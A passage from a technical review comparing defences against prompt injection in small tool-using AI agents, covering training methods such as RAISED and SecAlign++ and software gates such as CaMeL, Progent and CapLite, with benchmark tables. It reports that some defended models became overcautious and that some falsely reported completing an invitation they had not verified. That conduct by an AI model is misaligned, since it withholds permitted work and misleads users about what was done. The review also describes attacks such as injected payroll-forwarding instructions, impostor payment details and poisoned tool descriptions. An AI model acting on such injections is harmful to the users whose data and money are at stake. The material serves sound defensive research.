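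Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to one-sided training data. The examples repeatedly train the model not to follow instructions in tool outputs, and few or none reward it for acting on a tool output when it should. A model can satisfy them by reporting tool output but never acting on it.

They collected seven such tasks for Gemma-4-12B, four from AgentDojo and AgentDyn and three of their own. The original model completed all seven. The copy trained with SecAlign++, the recipe from *Meta-SecAlign*, completed three, and the copy trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none. On four more tasks with Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a larger open model from Nvidia, the original completed all four, the SecAlign++ copy completed two, and the supervised fine-tuning copy completed none.

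In some of the failures, the model is only overcautious. When a tool's output showed that a course's syllabus had to be published before enrolment could open, the SecAlign++ copy asked the user whether to publish it. Other failures are worse because the user doesn't find out about them. When asked to invite a collaborator, both defended copies reported that the invitation had gone out, although neither had completed the verification step.

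These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers chose tasks that the original model completes and at least one defended copy doesn't. AgentDyn gives a better idea of the scale, since each of its tasks contains at least one instruction that the agent has to follow. SecAlign++ training lowered Gemma-4-12B's benign utility by 7 points on AgentDojo and by 16 on AgentDyn. The explanation predicts this larger drop on AgentDyn, but AgentDyn's tasks are also about twice as long, so a slightly lower chance of getting each step right would produce a similar pattern.

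### Learning from the model's own clean behaviour

RAISED, the remedy that Dhouib and colleagues propose, has two stages, both of which rely mainly on a frozen copy of the original model.

In the first stage, self-generation, the frozen copy creates tool-use tasks. For each one, it writes a small simulated world, three to six working tools, a user request, and a program that checks whether the request was fulfilled. The prompts steer it towards tasks in which the agent must act on tool outputs. For example, a necessary step may appear only in a tool output, an error message may give the correct record to use, or an action that looks final may return "pending". For 30% of the tasks with a hidden step, the prompt asks for guidance worded like an injection, so the agent can't tell from the wording alone whether to follow it. In some other tasks, the agent needs a fact that only the user knows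 and should ask the user for it.

The frozen copy then attempts its own tasks, and the software keeps only the runs that pass the check. In a separate call, the same model writes injections for some of the tool outputs in those runs. The prompt for that call includes the tool output and the attacker's goal but not the user's request. This continues until there are 10,000 successful runs.

In the second stage, self-distillation, a trainable copy called the student reads these runs. The loss is

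L = average over runs of Σ_i D_KL( q_i ‖ p_θ(· | h′_i) ),

where i counts the tokens that the frozen model wrote, q_i is the frozen model's probabilities for token i on the clean run, and p_θ is the student's. The student's context, h′_i, is the clean one half of the time and has injections added the other half. The target q_i stays the same either way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen model in the inbox example receives six harmless e-mails and assigns a 95% probability to starting the summary and 5% to everything else. The student receives the same e-mails plus the injected instruction about the payroll file, and assigns only 40% to starting the summary. The divergence at that token is about 0.70. It falls to about 0.001 once the student assigns 94% to starting the summary despite the injection. When the student receives the clean inbox, the same loss penalises any departure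 from the original behaviour, which limits drift. Because the legitimate parts of each tool output stay in place, the student can't reach a low loss by ignoring tool outputs altogether.

To save space, the software stores the frozen model's probabilities for its 256 most likely tokens and combines the rest. This takes about 15 gigabytes for 10,000 runs.

The method can't improve on the model it starts from. If the original model picks the wrong tool on clean input, the student learns to pick the wrong tool under attack.

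### How much skill RAISED preserves

Dhouib and colleagues tested three models, of which only Gemma-4-12B is small. The results for trained models are averages of three training runs.

| Model | Training | AgentDojo: benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None added | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
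| | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| | RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B (larger) | None added | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| | SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 47.7% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| | RAISED | 50.2% | 46.4% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 25.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (larger) | None added | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 4.2% |
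| | SecAlign++ | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 1.5% |
| | RAISED | 87.3% | 84.1% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 65.1% | 0.1% |

Gemma-4-12B was one of the most skilled small models in Xu and colleagues' AgentDojo runs and the easiest to attack. Its scores here before resistance training are close to the ones they reported. RAISED cut attack success from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. It lowered benign utility by 1 point, which is one task out of 97, while SecAlign++ reached the same resistance but lowered benign utility by 7 points.

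RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ in preserving benign utility is mostly limited to this model. On the two larger models, SecAlign++ did not reduce benign utility on AgentDojo and reduced it by at most 3 points on AgentDyn. RAISED's benefit on those models was greater resistance, most clearly on Nemotron.

Ordinary tool-use benchmarks would have missed the damage SecAlign++ did to Gemma-4-12B, a 16-point loss on tasks where the agent must follow a tool's directions. The researchers ran five such benchmarks without attacks, including the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard. The SecAlign++ copy lost 1 point on the Berkeley tasks (57.0% to 56.0%) and gained on the other four, by as much as 10 points on a test of office work. RAISED's changes ranged from almost nothing to a gain of 6 points. These results also weaken the case that drift from the original model harms tool use. The copy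 trained by preference optimisation had presumably drifted further, yet it used tools at least as well on most of these benchmarks.

How much skill a model loses also depends on when training stops. For the main comparison, Dhouib and colleagues stopped SecAlign++ training after 313 steps. Training Nemotron for twice as many steps lowered attack success from 4.0% to 0.7% on AgentDojo and from 7.8% to 3.0% on AgentDyn. Its function-calling score hardly changed (33.0% to 31.8%), but its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 48.3% to 42.8%. Its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. It still solved about 87% of HumanEval, another programming test, so it probably had not forgotten how to program. A change in how it presents its answers may better explain the MBPP drop.

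All the attacks in these tests were static. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, the attack system that learns from a target's responses, but its reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of resistance. PISmith did work against other small models in tests by He and colleagues, which suggests that a more patient attacker might have done better here too.

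### The loss function or the data?

RAISED differs from SecAlign++ in both its loss and its training examples, so comparing the two methods can't show which difference matters. SecAlign++ trains on general instructions with no tool calls. To separate the two effects, Dhouib and colleagues trained more copies of Gemma-4-12B on five of the six combinations of three losses and two data sets. One data set was the self-generated tasks. The other was Glaive, a public collection of synthetic tool-use conversations, with an instruction from one conversation planted in the tool output of another.

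| Data | Loss | AgentDojo: benign utility | Attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Glaive | Preference optimisation | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Self-generated | Preference optimisation | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
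| Self-generated | Self-distillation | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

On AgentDojo, the training data mattered more than the choice between preference optimisation and self-distillation. Switching from Glaive to the self-generated tasks added about 3 points of benign utility with either loss, while switching the loss added only about 1. On AgentDyn, the two changes added similar amounts, between 4 and 7 points each. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could do fewer than a third of the AgentDyn tasks it could do before.

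The researchers then generated new tasks without steering the model towards ones that depend on a tool's guidance. With self-distillation, benign utility fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, almost the same as with Glaive. So the model's earlier tasks helped because they included ones that depend on a tool's guidance, not simply because the model wrote them. This is the best evidence that missing examples of legitimate guidance cause part of the drop in utility. But AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, and results varied by up to 3.5 points between repeated training runs, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the drop comes from the data and how much from the training loss.

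A teacher that sees clean text doesn't by itself prevent a loss of tool-use skill either. SecOPD also uses such a teacher, but in tests by He and colleagues it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's benign utility on AgentDojo from 93.8% to 84.5%. PIPETTE's reinforcement learning left it at 92.8%.

### Refusal training and system-prompt training

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) reports a much larger loss in Qwen3-4B after training on AgentAlign, a set of 18,749 examples that mixes harmful requests and refusals with records of harmless tool use. The model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks fell from 64.0% to 17.0%, and its score on API-Bank fell from 85.6% to 64.8%. Letting the model work through 20 ordinary tasks first did not restore the skill.

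The multi-turn score may have fallen further because errors accumulate. If training cut the chance of getting each step right by a quarter, the model would complete a five-step task only about a quarter as often as before.

In return, the model became much safer with malicious users. On AgentHarm, a test with 176 harmful requests, the share it handled safely rose from 60.8% to 100%. But Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the model resists injections, so the result is a warning about refusal training and doesn't show how much tool-use skill a model loses when it is trained to resist injections.

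It is also uncertain whether the refusals caused the damage. Sun and colleagues believe that the model learned to avoid tool calls. That is plausible, but the damage could also have come from retraining all of the model's parameters on example answers from another source. Supervised fine-tuning on Glaive, which has no refusals of this kind, severely damaged Gemma-4-12B too. Training a copy only on AgentAlign's harmless records would separate the two explanations.

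According to Sun and colleagues, AgentAlign reported little loss of skill but measured it on harmless versions of AgentHarm's tasks, where the loss was easy to miss. The Berkeley tasks are harder because the agent has to make a series of correct calls that leave the simulated system in exactly the right state.

System-prompt training gives the opposite result. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, it improved both Llama-3.1-8B's resistance and its utility under attack on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. About a quarter of the roughly 151,000 training examples came from sets that include tool use, and about 12,500 contained attempts at prompt injection. When the researchers added preference optimisation, attack success fell from 0.9% to zero, but utility under attack also fell, from 31.8% to 28.2%. The 95% intervals for utility under attack before training and after each stage overlap,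 so the gain in skill is likely but not certain. The researchers didn't report benign utility, and part of the gain could come from the agent no longer being diverted from the user's task.

Mu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o, but tool-use skill did not collapse. This is probably in part because Llama-3.1-8B is a weak agent, so it had more to gain than to lose from learning GPT-4o's tool calls. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their training, which taught models to use reasoning to resist injections, raised benign utility for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it for the two more skilled Qwen3 models. When a small model is already good with tools, training it to imitate another model's answers is riskier, and its own behaviour on injection-free tasks is a better training target.

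### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

Trained copies of Gemma-4-12B with similar resistance differ widely in tool-use skill. On AgentDojo, their attack success rates all lie between 0.5% and 1.8%, but their benign utility ranges from 73.2% to 83.5%. On AgentDyn, attack success rates lie between 1.0% and 2.3%, and benign utility ranges from 17.5% to 60.0%. If resistance itself reduced skill, all the copies should show about the same drop, so these differences must come from the loss function and the training data.

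RAISED had the smallest loss, about one task on each benchmark, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Resistance itself therefore required at most that much loss in these tests. This suggests that a 12-billion-parameter model can become very hard to inject with the static attacks in these two benchmarks and remain about as useful as before. There is less evidence for smaller models, but PIPETTE also left Qwen3-4B's benign utility intact.

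Harder attacks may force a tradeoff between resistance and tool-use skill that no training method can remove. The model that wrote RAISED's injections couldn't see the user's request, so many of them probably had little to do with the task and were easier to tell from real guidance. An attacker who can guess the task could write something that fits it. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the rent according to the landlord's latest message, and an impostor sends a message with a new account number. If nothing in the text distinguishes it from a real one, any model will treat the two alike. An agent that acts on 90% of such messages will pay 90% of the genuine landlords and 90% of the impostors, and training can't lower the second figure without lowering the first. To do better, the agent needs information the message doesn't contain, such as a verified sender or a confirmation from the user.

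## Can software around the model protect a small agent?

Defences outside the model are appealing because ordinary code applies its rules whatever an e-mail contains. For example, a harness can hold back a payment until the user confirms the account number, even if the model has mistaken an impostor's message for the landlord's. But the rules must fit the task, and in several well-known defences the agent's own model writes them, so a model that plans badly may also write bad rules.

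### What the model writes and what the code enforces

In CaMeL, the model sees the user's request but no tool output, and writes a program that makes the necessary tool calls. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and applies security policies that CaMeL's designers wrote by hand. A second, quarantined copy of the model handles text from the tools. In the inbox example, the instruction to forward the payroll file can't add a step to the program, because the program was already written when the instruction arrived.

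*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent with a privilege policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls according to the tool's name and arguments. One rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Code checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. Some tasks need tools that the request doesn't mention, so the model proposes changes to the policy after reading tool output. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change adds permissions. Any change that does needs approval, and the rest take effect at once.

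*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent still depends on the model to filter malicious instructions out of tool output. The solver can flag a dangerous addition, but someone has to reject it. Shi and colleagues approved every addition automatically in most of their tests, to represent a careless user.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model plan all its tool calls before it reads any tool output. The plan is a dependency graph, which shows which calls need results from others, and the model leaves unknown arguments blank. During the run, it fills in the blanks and may add calls that only read data, but code blocks any new call that would change something. The block doesn't help when the user and the attacker want the same kind of action. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, an injection only has to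 change the account number in the planned payment. IPIGuard tries to prevent this by letting the model make a fake call for the injected instruction, so that it treats the instruction as finished and fills in the real payment correctly.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires an expected sequence of tools and a checklist for each tool's arguments. The software lets the agent depart from the sequence to read something. If the agent departs to change data or contact someone, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. DRIFT also uses a model to find instructions in tool output that conflict with the request, and deletes them. A weak model can therefore fail at several points.

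These defences all worked well on large hosted models. Progent cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo, and DRIFT cut GPT-4o-mini's from 30.7% to 1.4%. IPIGuard cut GPT-4o-mini's from 27.2% to 0.6% and lowered its benign utility by only 1 point. However, An and colleagues acknowledge that IPIGuard needs a model with reasonably strong planning skills.

### The same defences on open models

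Xu and colleagues tested the four defences on the 15 open models whose results without defences appeared earlier. Each agent's own model did all the writing and judging. The table shows averages over the 15 models for AgentDojo's standard attack, and also includes CapLite, their own defence.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Models with a successful attack | Tokens per run |
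|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 15 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 14 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 13 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 11 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 3 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT reduced the number of successful attacks on the small model by 71%, 81% and 91%, respectively. The remaining attack success rates were still higher than on the hosted models, and the defenses lowered benign utility more. IPIGuard, for example, lowered it by 19 points on the small model, compared with 1 point on GPT-4o-mini.

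With CaMeL, a mistake in the program usually means that nothing runs, whereas a mistake in a policy can let an attack through. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, even after up to ten repair attempts. The figure was 68% on Granite-4.2-8B, because the model returned no code at all. Of the 20 successful attacks on CaMeL, 17 were on LFM2.5-2.6B.

Some of the models with no successful attacks also completed few of the user's tasks. As noted earlier, this was true of all four models on which DRIFT stopped every attack. It was also true of Granite-4.2-8B with CaMeL, which completed 7.3% of the user's tasks under attack.

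Small differences in how a model formats its tool calls can stop a defence from working. DRIFT's original software removed the first and last characters of each tool call, which were supposed to be brackets. Small models often leave the brackets out, so the software removed part of the call itself and the agent ran no tools. Xu and colleagues had to fix this before they could test DRIFT fairly.

One model, Llama-3.1-8B, became easier to attack with a defence. Without one, 33 attacks succeeded, compared with 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. IPIGuard may have had this effect because it prompts the model to plan every call that might be relevant and to open any links, documents or unread e-mails it finds. A weak agent that would otherwise have stopped early might then read more of the attacker's text. Llama-3.1-8B did use about five times as many tokens with IPIGuard as without it.

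Larger models didn't clearly write better rules. With Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% on Qwen3-1.7B to 14.2% on Qwen3-32B, but the rate without it rose too. The number of successful attacks with Progent was 44% of the number without it on the smallest Qwen3 model, 32% and 22% on the next two sizes, and 47% on the largest. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between capability and any defence's failure rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. CaMeL is a partial exception, since the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% on the smallest Gemma 4 model to 3.3% on the largest.

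Some combinations of model and defense did better than average. On Qwen3.5-9B, DRIFT cut successful attacks from 114 to 12, while utility under attack fell from 84.4% to 73.6%. On Qwen3-8B, it cut successful attacks from 181 to 21 and raised utility under attack from 36.1% to 51.0%.

Two features of the set-up may make the defences look worse than they could be. Xu and colleagues turned off the models' written reasoning, which might have helped them plan and program. They also describe Progent's policy being updated after every successful call, but mention no step for approving the updates. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, rejecting all additions to the policy was safer than accepting them, so a stricter setting might have stopped some of the 676 attacks.

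### How CapLite works

CapLite lets a small model propose actions but not decide which ones the user has authorised. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the time of Friday's meeting in the inbox and send it to maria@example.com. The run then goes as follows:

1. Code sorts the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. Tools that get or search only read data, while tools that send, pay or delete make changes. Code blocks any tool that it can't classify. It also marks the arguments that determine whom or what a change affects, such as recipients, amounts, accounts and file identifiers.
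2. The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan of up to ten calls. Here it plans a search of the inbox and one e-mail to Maria, with the message left blank. No later step can add, remove or reorder the calls that make changes.
3. The model searches the inbox. It can choose new searches as it learns more, but it can only use tools that read. If an e-mail tells it to open a web address, code refuses unless the user's request contains that address.
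4. The model fills in the blanks. For a missing recipient or amount, it can only choose from values that code has found in both the tool output and the user's request. It writes the text of the message freely.
5. Before each change, code checks that every marked argument exactly matches something in the request. A request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1. If a value is missing, the software asks the user to confirm it.

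After this, the model writes its answer to the user. An instruction to e-mail the payroll file to a stranger fails even if the model tries to follow it, because the plan contains no such e-mail and the request doesn't contain the stranger's address.

Each half of this design stops some attacks that the other misses. Xu and colleagues removed one part at a time on eight of the models, in 7,432 attacked runs. When they let the model add changes to the plan after reading tool output, 53 attacks succeeded, because an attacker can sometimes use names or amounts the user has mentioned. When they removed the check on arguments but kept the fixed plan, 106 attacks succeeded. Without any defence, 1,258 succeeded, so the fixed plan alone stops most attacks of this kind.

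With both parts in place, none of the 13,935 standard attacks succeeded, nor did any of the attacks Xu and colleagues designed against CapLite itself. These results are stronger evidence of security than the same results from a trained model would be, because they follow from how the software works. An adaptive attacker can keep rewording an e-mail but can't add an address to the user's request.

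### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers actions but not text, so in the example an injection could still get the model to send Maria the wrong time or include something confidential in the message. It could also change a date in a planned call or affect the final answer. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker only wants a certain sentence to appear in the answer, and an agent with CapLite repeated it. CaMeL didn't, because the part that writes its answer never read the text containing the injection.

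The guarantee also depends on code sorting the tools and arguments correctly. Xu and colleagues compared CapLite's classifications with labels from a language model. They matched for all 74 tools, but differed for 22 of the 79 arguments of tools that make changes. The language model labeled 17 of those 22 arguments as security-relevant, while CapLite classified them as dates or settings. These 17 included payment dates and a file-sharing permission.

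All these results come from AgentDojo, which suits a defence that fixes its plan in advance. An agent that has to follow a checkout page's instructions would probably fail far more often with CapLite.

### Where the lost utility goes

CapLite lowers average utility under attack by 21 points compared with undefended agents, but skilled models lose much more. Utility under attack fell from 84.4% to 33.2% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 80.9% to 35.1% on Qwen3.5-4B. On Qwen3-1.7B, which could do little to begin with, it fell only from 14.2% to 13.4%.

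Most of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. Xu and colleagues traced CapLite's 1,046 failures on tasks with no attack. In 43%, the plan contained the wrong changes or lacked one the task needed. In another 38%, nothing stopped the run but the result was still wrong. A fixed list of calls, unlike a program, also can't repeat a step for every e-mail in a folder or choose between two actions based on what an e-mail contains.

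The test counted every request for confirmation as a failure, because no user was there to answer. This makes CapLite look somewhat worse than it would be in practice, but it doesn't explain most of the loss. Such requests occurred in at most 123 of the 1,046 failures. Even if a user had answered and all those tasks had succeeded, benign utility would have risen from 28.1% to about 37%, still far below the undefended 59.4%.

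The final check on arguments reduces benign utility less than the rest of the design does. On the eight models in the removal tests, benign utility was 47.2% with no defence, 31.2% with CapLite minus the check, and 25.6% with the full defence. A better planner would therefore recover more utility than a looser check.

### Simpler measures

Xu and colleagues tested AgentDojo's four simple built-in defences on the same eight models. Before the run, the tool filter has the model list the tools it needs and removes the others. Spotlighting puts markers around tool output and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them. A third defence repeats the user's request after every tool call. The fourth is a separate classifier that stops the run if it detects an injection in tool output.

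| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 37.4% | 16.9% | 32,500 |
| Tool filter | 32.7% | 31.2% | 3.0% | 11,100 |
| Spotlighting | 43.7% | 36.7% | 16.5% | 30,000 |
| Repeated request | 47.6% | 40.3% | 13.0% | 83,100 |
| Injection detector | 26.7% | 19.5% | 3.0% | 23,000 |

On these models, the tool filter let through 226 attacks, compared with 348 for IPIGuard and 466 for Progent, and it used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. Its utility under attack was only about 2 to 4 points lower than theirs. But the filter can't help when the user's task needs the same tool as the attacker's. If the user asks the agent to e-mail Maria, the mail tool stays available, and nothing checks the recipient.

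Warnings in the prompt worked better in INFUSE, the command-line benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow only the text inside them, and repeated a short reminder after everything the agent read. They tested this on the same especially vulnerable tasks that they used to test source labels. The average judged attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell to 1.4%. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers built to filter chat messages, left the average at about 44%.

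The warnings' effect on task completion under attack varied widely. Completion rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B, the larger of the two small models tested. These figures are rough because, for most models, the tests with and without warnings used somewhat different sets of tasks. An attacker could also try to imitate the brackets, since they are only text, like the source labels.

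Warnings helped a lot in INFUSE, but spotlighting, which also tells the model to ignore embedded instructions, did almost nothing in AgentDojo. It isn't obvious why. INFUSE repeats its reminder after every command, which may matter, and the models and attacks were also different.

### Gates at the command line

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to INFUSE. Neither measurably reduced the judged attack success rate on any of the five models, two of which were open, and Progent cut Gemma-3-12B's task completion from 23.6% to 6.0%. By contrast, the judged attack success rate was 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model with *Meta-SecAlign* training and 25.8% for the original Llama-3.1-8B.

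Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because INFUSE's judge also counts attacks that the agent only begins. Training can keep an agent from starting an attack, but a gate only acts after the model has chosen a command. If an agent tried to upload a private key and the gate stopped it, the judge could therefore still count the agent as compromised. Checking what happened to the files and accounts would test a gate more fairly.

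The setting is also difficult for this type of defence because a shell command can do almost anything, and the same command that edits a configuration file for the user can edit it for an attacker. A mail tool, by contrast, has a separate argument for the recipient, which code can compare with the user's request. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which were simpler than the full systems.

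### Defences against poisoned tools

*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested eight defences on four small open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite. The models had to choose the correct function for each of 172 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The attacker wanted them to call a function that would delete a database table. The instruction to do so was in the user's message or in the tools' descriptions and code, so the study didn't test injections in tool output.

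Without a defence, Qwen3-8B was both the most accurate of the four models, choosing correctly 92% of the time, and the easiest to attack. The three types of attack succeeded against it 94%, 95% and 74% of the time. The most successful defence against poisoned descriptions used another model to rewrite each description from the tool's code, which reduced the success rate of those attacks to zero.

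Another defence added a secret code to the name of every genuine tool and rejected any call without it. This blocked every call to the malicious function. The check didn't rely on the model's judgement, but the model still had to copy the codes exactly. Llama-3.2-3B couldn't do this, so the software rejected its correct calls as well.

Four of the other six defences used a small language model as a guard. One detected every attack in the user's message with no false alarms, but was ineffective against poisoned tools. Another checked whether each tool call suited the request, and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of calls when there was no attack. If these errors were independent, an 11% rate would interrupt about 44% of tasks that need five calls. Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that guard models are not yet practical for this purpose.

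None of this would protect the payroll file, because the tools in the inbox example are genuine and accurately described, and the attacker only needs the ordinary mail tool.

### Compared with training the model

Gemma-4-12B allows a rough comparison between software and training, since its undefended results were similar in both sets of tests. Xu and colleagues' results for this model were:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
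|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| Progent | 72.2% | 64.3% | 12.7% |
| IPIGuard | 75.3% | 67.5% | 4.1% |
| DRIFT | 53.6% | 57.1% | 3.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 55.5% | 0% |
| CapLite | 41.2% | 42.0% | 0% |

RAISED training cut the attack success rate to about 1% and lowered this model's benign utility by only 1 point, while the two defences that stopped every attack lowered it by 28 and 40 points. Training is clearly the better choice against AgentDojo's standard attack. But the 1% was measured against a static attack, and the rate could be much higher against someone who keeps rewriting the injection. CapLite's protection of recipients and amounts doesn't depend on the injection's wording. That protection may be worth a large loss of utility for an agent that can move money. If the agent mostly summarises e-mails, CapLite still lowers utility a lot and leaves the summary itself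 unprotected.

A host can also combine the two. Shi and colleagues added Progent to the 70-billion-parameter *Meta-SecAlign* model, and the attack success rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. GPT-4o wrote the policy in that test, which suggests that a stronger model could write the rules for a small agent. Writing Progent's first policy requires only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so the private mail could stay on the device. With GPT-4o as the agent, that first policy cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% without any later updates. Updating the policy during the run would send tool output to the stronger model, so the user would lose some of the privacy that a local agent is supposed to provide.
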